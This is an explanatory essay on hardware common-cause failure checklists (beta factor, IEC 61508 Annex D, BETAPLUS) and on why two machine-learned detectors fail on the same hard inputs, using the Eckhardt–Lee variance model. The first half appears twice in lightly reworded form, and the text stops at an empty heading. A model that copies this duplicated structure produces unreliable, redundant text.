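# Hardware separation and diversity criteria applied to machine-learned components

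## What do hardware common-cause checklists give credit for?

A common-cause checklist is a list of scored questions about a safety system's design and upkeep, which engineers use to judge how likely its redundant parts are to fail together. They either convert the total score into a number for a reliability calculation or compare it with a pass mark. The best-known checklist is an annex to IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. Engineers in process plants, railways and machine building use it or a similar list.

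The checklists were designed for relays, valves, pressure sensors and circuit boards. Some safety systems now contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. An engineer can score two neural networks with the same checklist, but whether the total means anything depends on what the points originally stood for.

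### Redundant channels and voting

A channel is an element, or a group of elements, that can carry out a safety function without help from the others. Engineers use "M out of N" (MooN) to mean that M of the N parallel channels must work. A one-out-of-two (1oo2) system needs only one working channel, so the function survives if the other fails. A two-out-of-three (2oo3) system needs two channels to agree, which also keeps a single faulty sensor from shutting the plant down unnecessarily. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by a group of organisations that apply the standard, gives the example of a pressure protection system with three pressure transmitters voting 2oo3, two processors voting 1oo2 and two shut-off valves voting 1oo2.

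All of this helps only if the channels fail separately. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study of Norwegian oil and gas installations, splits the shared cause into a root cause, which does the damage, and a coupling factor, which is whatever the channels have in common that exposes them all to it. Sand in a pipe wears out a valve, and two similar valves in the same stretch of pipe wear out together. A wrong calibration procedure spoils one transmitter, or every similar transmitter on the vessel if the same technician calibrates them all. An engineer can address the root cause by filtering the sand, or the coupling factor by moving one of the transmitters to another pipe segment.

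### The beta factor and its arithmetic

K. N. Fleming introduced the simplest way to quantify common-cause failure in the nuclear industry of the mid-1970s. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that also take down the other channels. If a channel fails at a rate λ, shared failures occur at the rate βλ and independent ones at (1 − β)λ. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, revisits Fleming's own example, a pair of diesel generators. Operating data from US nuclear plants gave a failure rate of 0.001 per hour and a β of 0.133, so failures that took out both machines occurred at a rate of 0.000133 per hour.

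Many safety systems sit idle until something goes wrong. The figure that matters for them is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the system does not respond when the plant needs it. A valve can seize without anybody knowing until the next proof test, a periodic check that it still works. Write τ for the time between proof tests. For a 1oo2 pair with hidden failures of this sort, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give the approximation

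PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The squared term is the chance that both channels have failed separately. At time t after the last test, each channel has failed with a probability of about λt, so both have failed with a probability of about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval. The other term is the chance of a common-cause failure, which can happen at any moment between tests and so stays hidden for half the interval on average. Because λτ is small, squaring it makes the first term tiny, but the common-cause term is not squared.

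The valves in the 61508 Association's example show what follows. Each has 2.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours and gets a proof test once a year, so λτ is about 0.018. One valve alone would fail on about 92 of every 10,000 demands. The formula gives these results for a pair:

| Beta factor | Valves fail separately (per 10,000 demands) | Common-cause failure (per 10,000 demands) | Total | Common-cause share |
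|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0% |
| 1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 45% |
| 2% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 63% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 82% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 91% |

Without common-cause failures, adding the second valve makes the system about eighty times less likely to fail. With a beta factor (β) of 10%, the improvement is only ninefold, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared failures. Independent and common-cause failures contribute equally when β is about 1.2%. If the valves failed a tenth as often, the contributions would be equal at a β of about 0.12%. The common-cause term is β times the failure probability of one valve, so a pair with a β of 10% can never be more than ten times as good as a single valve.

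Adding channels does not help much either in the basic model, where a common-cause failure affects every channel. Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for a 2oo3 system has the same common-cause term. In practice, engineers correct β for the voting arrangement. The 61508 Association multiplies it by 1.5 for the 2oo3 transmitters, which raises their failure probability from 2.4 to 3.4 per 10,000 demands.

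These differences give whoever sets β a large influence on whether a design passes. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, and level 3 requires fewer than 10 failures per 10,000 demands. The valve pair alone exceeds that limit with a β of 10%, but with a β of 5% it leaves some room for failures of the sensors and processors.

### The questions of IEC 61508-6 Annex D

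Fleming had failure records to work from, and most engineers do not. Annex D of part 6 of IEC 61508 is the substitute. It consists of 37 yes-or-no questions in eight groups:

| Group | Questions | What the questions concern |
|---|---|---|
| Separation and segregation | 5 | Separate boards, cabinets and cable routes |
| Diversity and redundancy | 9 | Different technologies, designs and people |
| Complexity, design, application, maturity, experience | 6 | Simple designs with a record of use in the field |
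| Assessment, analysis and feedback of data | 3 | Study of past failures and changes to the design |
| Procedures and human interface | 8 | Written maintenance procedures, fewer chances for human error |
| Competence, training, safety culture | 2 | Designers and maintainers who understand common causes |
| Environmental control | 3 | Temperature, humidity, access by personnel |
| Environmental testing | 1 | Tests under the expected heat, dust and vibration |

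There are separate score columns for the logic subsystem (the electronics that make the decision) and for the sensors and final elements (the parts that measure and the parts that act, such as valves). A yes adds the points for that question and a no adds nothing. Each answer carries two scores, X and Y. Govardhan Rao reproduces the scores for separation:

| Separation question | Logic X | Logic Y | Sensors X | Sensors Y |
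|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels on separate printed-circuit boards | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Channels in separate cabinets | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Signal cables on separate routes throughout | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

(For sensors and final elements, the questions about boards and cabinets apply to each channel's control electronics.) A logic subsystem with all of these features scores 7 X points and 3 Y points, 10 in total.

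The split accounts for self-testing. A common cause often affects the two channels at different times. An overheating cabinet may disable one board well before the other, and frequent enough self-tests will reveal the first failure while the second board still works. IEC 61508 therefore has two beta factors, β for failures that the self-tests cannot detect and β_D for those that they can. The engineer gets β from the sum X + Y and β_D from X(Z + 1) + Y, where Z comes from a table. If Z were 1, the 10 points for separation would become 17. Part of the credit therefore assumes that the channels fail one after the other, with enough time in between for somebody or something to notice the first failure.

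A last table converts the total into a beta factor (β), with more points giving a lower β. The values range from 5% down to 0.5% for logic subsystems and from 10% down to 1% for sensors and final elements. Hauge and colleagues object that an engineer who improves the separation of the channels will usually see no change in β, because reaching the next value takes better answers to several questions.

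### BETAPLUS and the machinery standard

BETAPLUS, developed by the firm Technis, is a commercial method related to Annex D, and its checklist has more detailed scores. O'Reilly's *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* lists the maximum score for each feature in two columns, A and B, and the assessor can award from 0 to 100% of that maximum.

| Feature | A (maximum) | B (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
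| All signal cables separate at all positions | 15 | 52 |
| Channels on separate printed-circuit boards | 85 | 55 |
| *or* in separate racks | 90 | 60 |
| *or* in separate rooms or buildings | 95 | 65 |
| One electronic channel, one mechanical or pneumatic | 100 | 25 |
| *or* one electronic or computer channel, one relay channel | 90 | 25 |
| *or* one computer channel, one hardwired electronic channel | 70 | 25 |

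Most of the credit for distance comes from putting the channels on separate boards, which earns up to 140 points over the two columns. Moving one channel into another building adds only 20 more. A computer and a relay are about as different as two electrical devices can be, but pairing them earns 115 points, fewer than two identical computers can earn for being on separate boards. The scoring makes sense if the usual shared cause is something physical that happens to a circuit board.

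ISO 13849-1, the standard for machine control systems, doesn't use a beta table. Its scoring process also covers measures against common-cause failure, but the designer only has to reach a total of 65, according to *PL Parameters*, a guide from the sensor maker Keyence. A machine with 90 points gets no more credit than one with 66, so the method doesn't reward going further. The pass mark makes the method quick, but it also means that designers and assessors will argue about the last few points below it. IEC 62061, another machinery standard, keeps the beta factor and shortens the checklist to six headings.

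### What each defence should stop

Separation protects against causes that act in one location, such as a fire, a burst pipe or a short circuit on a shared board. If the channels are far enough apart, the event reaches only one of them.

Using different technologies protects against a weakness in one type of part. If a type of processor has a flaw that shows up at a certain voltage, a relay will not have the same flaw. The checklist questions on this point cover the sensing principle as well as the electronics, for example whether a pressure sensor is used alongside a temperature sensor. Hauge and colleagues note that the more kinds of device a site has, the less often a technician works on each one, and that this unfamiliarity makes mistakes more likely.

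Independent teams are a defence against designers' mistakes. One BETAPLUS question, which O'Reilly's *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria* reproduces, is whether separate people developed the channels from separate requirements "with no communication between them". The hope is that two teams that don't communicate will not misunderstand the problem in the same way.

Staggered testing means that staff test and service the channels at different times, so that one person cannot spoil both in the same session. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) merges the standard's questions with those of other checklists, and includes the condition that one channel must pass its self-tests before maintenance starts on the next. Staggering also shortens the time a shared failure can stay hidden. If staff test each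 of the two valves in the example yearly, six months apart, they test one valve every six months. A failure of both then stays hidden for three months on average instead of six, provided that the technician who finds one dead valve checks the other, and the common-cause term drops by half. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) accordingly treats staggered and simultaneous tests separately in its formulas.

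Environmental qualification tests equipment over the range of heat, humidity, dust, corrosion and vibration that it will meet. It should prevent both channels from being placed in conditions that neither can withstand.

### Where the scores come from

The credits in hardware common-cause checklists are based mostly on engineering judgement. In an early predecessor, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, the assessor grades eight factors from a (worst) to e (best), and each grade has a weight. Poor separation adds 2,400 points, for example, and poor procedures add 3,000. The total divided by 50,000 is the beta factor (β). The worst grades add up to 15,100 points, which gives a β of 30%, and the best add up to 51 points, which gives about 0.1%. Experts chose all of these weights and fixed the two ends of the scale.

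The scores in Annex D have a similar origin, with less explanation. Govardhan Rao and colleagues could find no information on the basis for them, so they could not simply add their own questions and had to use a different formula. Rausand and Lundteigen call the scores "a bit arbitrary" and note that even designers find many of the questions hard to answer. BETAPLUS appears to have better evidence behind it. Its developers calibrated it against 25 field results, according to Wilde Analysis, a company that sells it, though that is still not many for a model with so many adjustable scores.

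Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications with staff from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into independent and shared ones. Their suggested beta factors range from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's data handbook. All the suggested values exceed 10%, the highest value that Annex D can produce. The count is imperfect because the reviewers often did not know which components belonged to the same safety function, and they treated failures from the same cause as common-cause failures even when the components were in different systems. The estimates also depend heavily on the formula used. Level transmitters had 54 failures, 13 of them in three shared events, and three reasonable formulas gave beta factors of 24%, 13% and 18%.

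Railway engineers have the opposite complaint. Govardhan Rao of the train maker Alstom reports that the company finds the Annex D values too high, which makes designs miss their targets and need extra measures that the real risk may not justify. Alstom has an interest in lower values, and the railway companies lack the failure databases that could settle the matter. The Norwegian figures seem to me stronger evidence, though they cover valves and detectors and have limited relevance to signalling electronics.

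## What do hardware common-cause checklists give credit for?

A common-cause checklist is a list of scored questions about a safety system's design and upkeep, which engineers use to judge how likely its redundant parts are to fail together. They add up the points, then either convert the total into a number for a reliability calculation or compare it with a pass mark. The best known of these lists is an annex to IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. Engineers in process plants, railways and machine building use it or a closely related list.

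The checklists were designed for relays, valves, pressure sensors and circuit boards. Some safety systems now contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. An engineer can fill in the same checklist for two neural networks and get a total score, but whether that score means anything depends on what the points originally represented.

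### Redundant channels and voting

A channel is an element, or a group of elements, that can carry out a safety function independently. Engineers describe arrangements of parallel channels as "M out of N", or MooN. A one-out-of-two (1oo2) system needs only one working channel, so the function survives if the other fails. A two-out-of-three (2oo3) system needs two channels to agree, which also keeps a single faulty sensor from shutting the plant down needlessly. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by a group of organisations that apply the standard, describes a pressure protection system with three pressure transmitters voting 2oo3, two processors voting 1oo2 and two shut-off valves voting 1oo2.

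Redundancy helps only if the channels fail separately. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a study of Norwegian oil and gas installations, splits the shared cause into a root cause, which does the damage, and a coupling factor, which is what the channels share that exposes them all to it. For example, sand in a pipe wears out valves, and two similar valves in the same stretch of pipe wear out together. A wrong calibration procedure spoils every similar transmitter on a vessel if the same technician calibrates them all. An engineer can address the root cause (filter the sand) or the coupling factor (move one of the transmitters to another pipe segment).

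### The beta factor and its arithmetic

K. N. Fleming introduced the simplest way to quantify common-cause failure in the nuclear industry in the mid-1970s. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that also cause the other channels to fail. If a channel fails at a rate λ, shared failures occur at the rate βλ and failures of that channel alone at the rate (1 − β)λ. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, revisits Fleming's example of a pair of diesel generators. Operating data from US nuclear plants gave a failure rate of 0.001 per hour and a β of 0.133, so both generators failed together at a rate of 0.000133 per hour.

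Many safety systems sit idle until something goes wrong. The figure that matters for them is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the system does not respond when the plant needs it. A valve can seize without anybody knowing until the next proof test, a periodic check that it still works. Write τ for the time between proof tests. For a 1oo2 pair with hidden failures of this sort, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give the approximation

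PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The squared term is the average probability that both channels have failed independently. At time t after the last test, each channel has failed with a probability of about λt, so the probability that both have failed is about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval. The other term is the common-cause failure, which can occur at any moment between tests and so stays hidden for half the interval on average. Because λτ is small, squaring it makes the squared term tiny, but the common-cause term is not squared.

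The valves in the 61508 Association's example show what follows. Each has 2.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours and gets a proof test once a year, so λτ is about 0.018. One valve alone would fail on about 92 of every 10,000 demands. The formula gives these results for a pair:

| Beta factor | Valves fail separately (per 10,000 demands) | Common-cause failure (per 10,000 demands) | Total | Common-cause share |
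|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0% |
| 1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 45% |
| 2% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 63% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 82% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 91% |

Without common-cause failures, the second valve makes the system about eighty times better. With a beta factor (β) of 10%, it makes the system nine times better, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from common-cause failures. Common-cause and independent failures contribute equally to the risk when β is about 1.2%. If the valves failed a tenth as often, the two contributions would be equal at a β of about 0.12%. The common-cause term is β times the failure probability of one valve, so a pair with a β of 10% can never be more than ten times as good as a single valve.

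Adding channels does not help much either in the basic model, which assumes that a common-cause failure hits every channel. Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for a 2oo3 system has the same common-cause term. In practice, engineers correct β for the voting arrangement. The 61508 Association multiplies β by 1.5 for the 2oo3 transmitters, which raises their failure probability from 2.4 to 3.4 per 10,000 demands.

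These differences matter because whoever sets β has a large influence on whether a design passes. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, and level 3 requires fewer than 10 failures per 10,000 demands. With a β of 10%, the valve pair alone fails that requirement, while a β of 5% leaves some room for failures in the sensors and processors.

### The questions of IEC 61508-6 Annex D

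Fleming had failure records to work from, and most engineers do not. Annex D of part 6 of IEC 61508 is the substitute. It consists of 37 yes-or-no questions in eight groups:

| Group | Questions | What the questions concern |
|---|---|---|
| Separation and segregation | 5 | Separate boards, cabinets and cable routes |
| Diversity and redundancy | 9 | Different technologies, designs and people |
| Complexity, design, application, maturity, experience | 6 | Simple designs with a record of use in the field |
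| Assessment, analysis and feedback of data | 3 | Study of past failures and changes to the design |
| Procedures and human interface | 8 | Written maintenance procedures, fewer chances for human error |
| Competence, training, safety culture | 2 | Designers and maintainers who understand common causes |
| Environmental control | 3 | Temperature, humidity, access by personnel |
| Environmental testing | 1 | Tests under the expected heat, dust and vibration |

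There are separate score columns for the logic subsystem (the electronics that make the decision) and for the sensors and final elements (the parts that measure and the parts that act, such as valves). A yes adds the points for that question and a no adds nothing. Each answer carries two scores, X and Y. Govardhan Rao reproduces the scores for separation:

| Separation question | Logic X | Logic Y | Sensors X | Sensors Y |
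|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels on separate printed-circuit boards | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Channels in separate cabinets | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Signal cables on separate routes throughout | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

(For sensors and final elements, the questions on boards and cabinets apply to each channel's control electronics.) A logic subsystem with all of these features scores 7 X points and 3 Y points, or 10 in total.

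The split exists because of self-testing. A common cause often does not reach both channels at the same moment. An overheating cabinet may destroy one board well before the other, and electronics that test themselves often enough will detect the first failure while the second board still works. IEC 61508 therefore has two beta factors, β for failures that the self-tests cannot detect and β_D for those that they can. The engineer gets β from the sum X + Y and β_D from the sum X(Z + 1) + Y, where Z comes from a table. If Z were 1, the 10 points for separation would become 17 in the second sum. Part of the credit therefore assumes that the channels fail one after the other, with a gap long enough for a self-test to catch the first failure.

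A last table converts the total into a beta factor (β), with more points giving a lower β. The values range from 5% down to 0.5% for logic subsystems and from 10% down to 1% for sensors and final elements. Hauge and colleagues object that an engineer who improves the separation of the channels will usually see no change in β, because reaching the next value takes better answers to several questions.

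### BETAPLUS and the machinery standard

BETAPLUS, from the firm Technis, is a commercial method related to Annex D. O'Reilly's *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* lists the maximum score for each feature in two columns, A and B, and the assessor can award from 0 to 100% of that maximum.

| Feature | A (maximum) | B (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| All signal cables separate at all positions | 15 | 52 |
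| Channels on separate printed-circuit boards | 85 | 55 |
| *or* in separate racks | 90 | 60 |
| *or* in separate rooms or buildings | 95 | 65 |
| One electronic channel, one mechanical or pneumatic | 100 | 25 |
| *or* one electronic or computer channel, one relay channel | 90 | 25 |
| *or* one computer channel, one hardwired electronic channel | 70 | 25 |

Most of the credit for distance comes from putting the channels on separate boards, which earns up to 140 points over the two columns. Moving one channel into another building adds only 20 more. Pairing a computer with a relay, two devices about as different as electrical devices can be, earns 115 points, less than two identical computers can earn by being on separate boards. These weights make sense if channels usually fail together because of something physical that happens to a circuit board.

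ISO 13849-1, the standard for machine control systems, also scores measures against common-cause failure, but it only requires a total of 65 points, according to *PL Parameters*, a guide from the sensor maker Keyence. This threshold makes the method quick, but a higher score earns no extra credit, so the method gives a design team no reason to exceed it. IEC 62061, another machinery standard, keeps the beta factor and shortens the checklist to six headings, which Rausand and Lundteigen expect many users to find simpler.

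### What each defence should stop

Separation protects against causes that affect one location, such as a fire, a burst pipe, or a short circuit on a shared board. If the channels are far enough apart, the event reaches only one of them.

Using different technologies protects against a weakness in one type of part. If a type of processor has a flaw that shows up at a certain voltage, a relay will not have the same flaw. The checklist questions about diversity cover the sensing principle as well as the electronics, for example whether a pressure sensor is used alongside a temperature sensor. Nuclear engineers have a separate score for diversity alone. Hauge and colleagues note that diversity can also lead to mistakes, because the more kinds of device a site has, the less often a technician works on each one.

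The BETAPLUS checklist gives credit for independent design teams, in the hope that two groups who never talk will not misunderstand the problem in the same way. One of its questions, reproduced in O'Reilly's *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria*, is whether the channels came from separate requirements and separate people "with no communication between them".

Staggered testing means that staff test and service the channels at different times, so that one person cannot damage both in the same session. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024), which merges the standard's questions with those of other checklists, includes the condition that the self-tests must run satisfactorily after maintenance on one channel before anyone starts on the next. Staggering also shortens the time a shared failure can go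 undetected. If the two valves of the example are each tested yearly, six months apart, a failure of both stays hidden for three months on average, instead of six with simultaneous tests, provided that the technician who finds one dead valve checks the other. The common-cause term then drops by half. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) therefore treats staggered and simultaneous tests separately in its formulas.

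Environmental qualification means testing equipment over the range of heat, humidity, dust, corrosion and vibration it will meet. It should prevent both channels from being placed in conditions that neither can withstand.

### Where the scores come from

The weights in hardware common-cause checklists come mostly from engineering judgement. In an early ancestor of these checklists, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, the assessor grades eight factors from a (worst) to e (best). Each grade has a weight in points, and experts chose all the weights. The worst grade for separation counts 2,400 points, and the worst grade for procedures 3,000. The beta factor is the sum of the points divided by 50,000. It ranges from about 0.1% if every factor gets the best grade (51 points) to 30% if every factor gets the worst (15,100 points).

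The scores in Annex D have a similar origin but come with less explanation. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found no information on the basis for them, so they could not add their own questions and had to use a different formula. Rausand and Lundteigen call the scores "a bit arbitrary" and note that even designers find many of the questions hard to answer. Wilde Analysis, a company that sells BETAPLUS, says the model was calibrated against 25 field results. That gives it a better claim to evidence, but 25 results is still not many for a model with so many adjustable scores.

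Hauge and colleagues worked with staff from six oil and gas installations to review some 12,000 maintenance notifications and sort the failures into independent and shared ones. Their suggested beta factors run from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. All are above 10%, the highest value that Annex D can produce. The records often did not show which components belonged to the same safety function, so the reviewers also counted shared failures of components in different systems. The estimates also depend heavily on the formula used. For level transmitters, 13 of the 54 failures fell into three shared events, and three formulas gave beta factors of 24%, 13% and 18%.

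Govardhan Rao, who works at the train maker Alstom, reports the opposite complaint from railway engineering. The company finds the Annex D values too high, so its designs miss their targets and need extra measures that the real risk may not justify. Alstom has an interest in lower numbers, and it lacks a failure database that could settle the matter. The Norwegian figures are stronger evidence, though they come from valves, detectors and transmitters rather than railway signalling. Govardhan Rao's other finding is less open to suspicion of bias. When she traced the causes of past railway events, most of the common-cause failures came from operation, whereas 20 of the 37 questions in Annex D concern the physical design.

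### Hardware, and the three kinds of failure

Annex D has a narrower scope than its use might suggest. The standard's abstract describes it as a method for quantifying "hardware-related common cause failures" (IEC, 2010), and the table of contents marks it as informative, meaning it is guidance, not a requirement.

SINTEF's *Use of the PDS Method for Railway Applications* explains that IEC 61508 divides failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures occur at unpredictable times because physical parts degrade. Systematic failures follow deterministically from flaws in specification, design, data or manufacture, so the same conditions will produce them again. Automotive engineers have added functional insufficiency, a limit in what a component can do even when nothing in it is broken.

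A trained network can have all of these failures, but in different places. The chip that runs it ages like any other chip, and a memory fault can corrupt the network's weights, which is random hardware failure. The trained function itself does not wear out. Mislabelled training data or a bug in the software that prepares the camera images causes systematic errors. A network trained correctly on good data will still miss some pedestrians, which is functional insufficiency. The line between the last two types is blurry, since a training set with too few night scenes could count as a flaw in the data or as an ordinary limit of the method. The distinction makes little difference for redundancy, because in both cases the failure recurs whenever the network receives the input that triggers it.

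Even for valves and sensors, the categories overlap. Hauge and colleagues observe that a failure that could affect several components always has the properties of a systematic one, with a wrong calibration procedure as a typical case. The beta factor avoids this problem by treating shared failures as a fixed fraction of all failures in the maintenance records. This shortcut is workable as long as the shared failures appear in those records along with the worn seals and dead boards.

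Two copies of one network on separate boards, in separate cabinets and with separate cables, get all 10 points for separation. That score is fair for the boards. But if the network misreads a camera image, both copies misread it at the same time, and there is no broken part for a self-test or a technician to find. Because β is a fraction of the hardware failure rate λ, which excludes this event, no choice of β can account for it.

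## Why do two learned channels fail on the same input?

The main objection to scoring learned components with a hardware checklist is that two channels can fail together because of the input they share. The checklist covers physical causes that affect both channels, such as those that make two valves seize together. When two pedestrian detectors miss the same pedestrian, the only thing that has reached both is the picture, which an engineer cannot filter out because both detectors need it. If learned channels usually fail together in this way, separating boards, cabinets and cable routes earns points for preventing causes that hardly matter, and a high total is no evidence that one detector will catch what the other misses.

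For a long time, hardware designers could ignore the possibility of two channels failing on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) noted in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that these designers assumed their components shared no design faults and failed mostly through separate wear. They asked how much redundancy helps without that assumption. They considered programs written by several teams to the same requirements, but their mathematics does not depend on a person having written the code, so it also applies to trained networks.

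### The difficulty function

Suppose a great many teams each train a pedestrian detector to the same specification, and every detector processes the same image, x. The share that miss the pedestrian is the value of the difficulty function, θ(x), which is the probability that a randomly chosen version of the component fails on input x. θ might be close to zero for an image of a pedestrian in clear daylight and 0.3 for one of a child half hidden behind a van at dusk. The model also needs a usage distribution, which gives the probability of meeting each input in service.

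Choose one detector and one input at random. The chance of a miss, p, is the average of θ over the inputs:

p = E[θ(X)]

Now choose two detectors independently, as if from two teams that never communicate. On any particular image x they fail independently, so both miss it with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over the inputs gives the probability of a coincident failure, in which both channels are wrong on the same input:

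P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²]

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging that definition gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities gives p², which leaves out the variance of θ. Since a variance is never negative, the average probability that both channels fail together is never below p². Eckhardt and Lee prove that it equals p² only if θ is the same for every input that can occur, meaning that no input is harder than any other.

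It may seem odd that two detectors can fail independently on every single image and still fail together too often. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain it as a matter of evidence. If detector A has just missed a pedestrian, the image was probably a hard one, so detector B is more likely than usual to miss it as well. In symbols,

P(B fails | A fails) = p + Var(θ)/p

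This is the fraction of one channel's failures that the other channel shares, which is the quantity that the beta factor expresses for hardware.

Two copies of the same network do worse than the formula predicts, because the second copy is not chosen independently. It misses everything the original misses, so the beta is 100%. Copies of a language model can differ because their word choice is partly random, but the difference may be small. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the failures of two AI agents that run on the same model. If the two agents fail equally often, at least 92% of one agent's failures are also failures of the other.

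### Two detectors with the same hard images

Some invented numbers show how large the variance term can be. Two detectors, A and B, come from separate training runs. On 1% of images each of them misses the pedestrian with probability 0.09, and on the other 99% with probability 0.0001. Each detector's overall miss rate is

0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000999

or about one miss per 1,000 images. The hard 1% accounts for 90% of those misses. Both detectors miss with probability

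0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001² = 0.000081

or 81 misses per million images. Multiplying the two miss rates would give one per million, so the pair fails together about 80 times as often as that calculation suggests. Dividing 0.000081 by 0.000999 gives a beta of about 8%.

A beta of 8% would not surprise an assessor, since Annex D allows up to 10% for sensors. The remedies in Annex D would not change it, though. Moving the detectors into separate rooms, with separate cables and power supplies, would raise the checklist score, but both would still receive the same image. Since θ depends only on the image, the pair would still miss 81 pedestrians per million.

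Improving the detectors on the hard images reduces joint failures. If better training halves the miss rate there, from 0.09 to 0.045, the joint miss rate falls by three quarters, to about 20 per million. If the developers instead eliminate every miss on the easy images, each detector's miss rate falls by 10% but the joint rate barely changes, so β rises to 9%. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, raised the same concern about hardware. He suspected that making each channel more reliable might not reduce the shared failures, in which case β would grow as the channels improved.

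A third independently trained detector would also help, whereas in the basic beta model a shared failure disables every channel, however many there are. All three would miss with probability 0.01 × 0.09³, or about 7 per million. This is about eleven times lower than the probability for the pair, but still far above the one per billion that independence would give.

### Giving the second detector different hard images

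Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption that both versions come from the same process. Two teams might have to use different programming languages or testing methods, for example. Each process then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. On a given input x, both versions fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over the inputs gives

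P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. It is negative when inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two channels then fail together less often than independent channels would. Eckhardt and Lee's result is the special case in which θ_A and θ_B are the same function, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.

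Detector B from the example can now have a different hard 1% of images, with no overlap with A's. Its miss rates stay the same, 0.09 on its hard images and 0.0001 elsewhere. Both detectors miss with probability

2 × 0.01 × 0.09 × 0.0001 + 0.98 × 0.0001² = 0.00000019

or 0.19 per million, about a fifth of the independent figure. Each detector on its own is exactly as good as before. Between full overlap and none, the results are as follows:

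| Share of A's hard images that are also hard for B | Both miss (per million images) | Multiple of the independent figure | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81 | 81 | 8.1% |
| 50% | 41 | 41 | 4.1% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 0% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.02% |

Two detectors would fail together as often as independent ones if they shared just 1% of their hard images, because two unrelated sets that each contain 1% of all images share 1% of their members by chance. Detectors that shared only 10% of their hard images would still fail together eight times as often as independent ones.

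Designers can try to build channels that have trouble with different inputs. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a car with two kinds of sensor, each with its own perception software. One channel has trouble with hidden or small objects, and the other with dense traffic and distant objects. The data are not from a real vehicle, and the two channels' difficult inputs can overlap, since a distant pedestrian may also look small to the first sensor, and dense traffic hides people.

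Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, and call it possibly "an interesting mathematical curiosity". They also warn against pursuing diversity regardless of its effect on reliability. If detector B's misses were independent of A's but B missed 10% of all pedestrians, the pair would miss about 100 per million, which is worse than the 81 per million of the two good detectors that struggle with the same images. With 2oo3 voting, a more diverse set of channels can even be less reliable than a uniform one.

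The covariance also depends on where the system operates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the covariance formula to AI models that write software and others that check it, and treats independence as a property of a pair of channels under a given usage distribution. It measures dependence with a coincident-failure ratio, which is 1 for independent channels, more than 1 if the channels fail together more often than independent ones would, and less than 1 if they do so less often. The third column of the table gives this ratio. If the cars with the two original detectors moved to a city where 5% of images were hard instead of 1%, their joint misses would rise from 81 to 405 per million.

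### How uneven difficulty is for real networks

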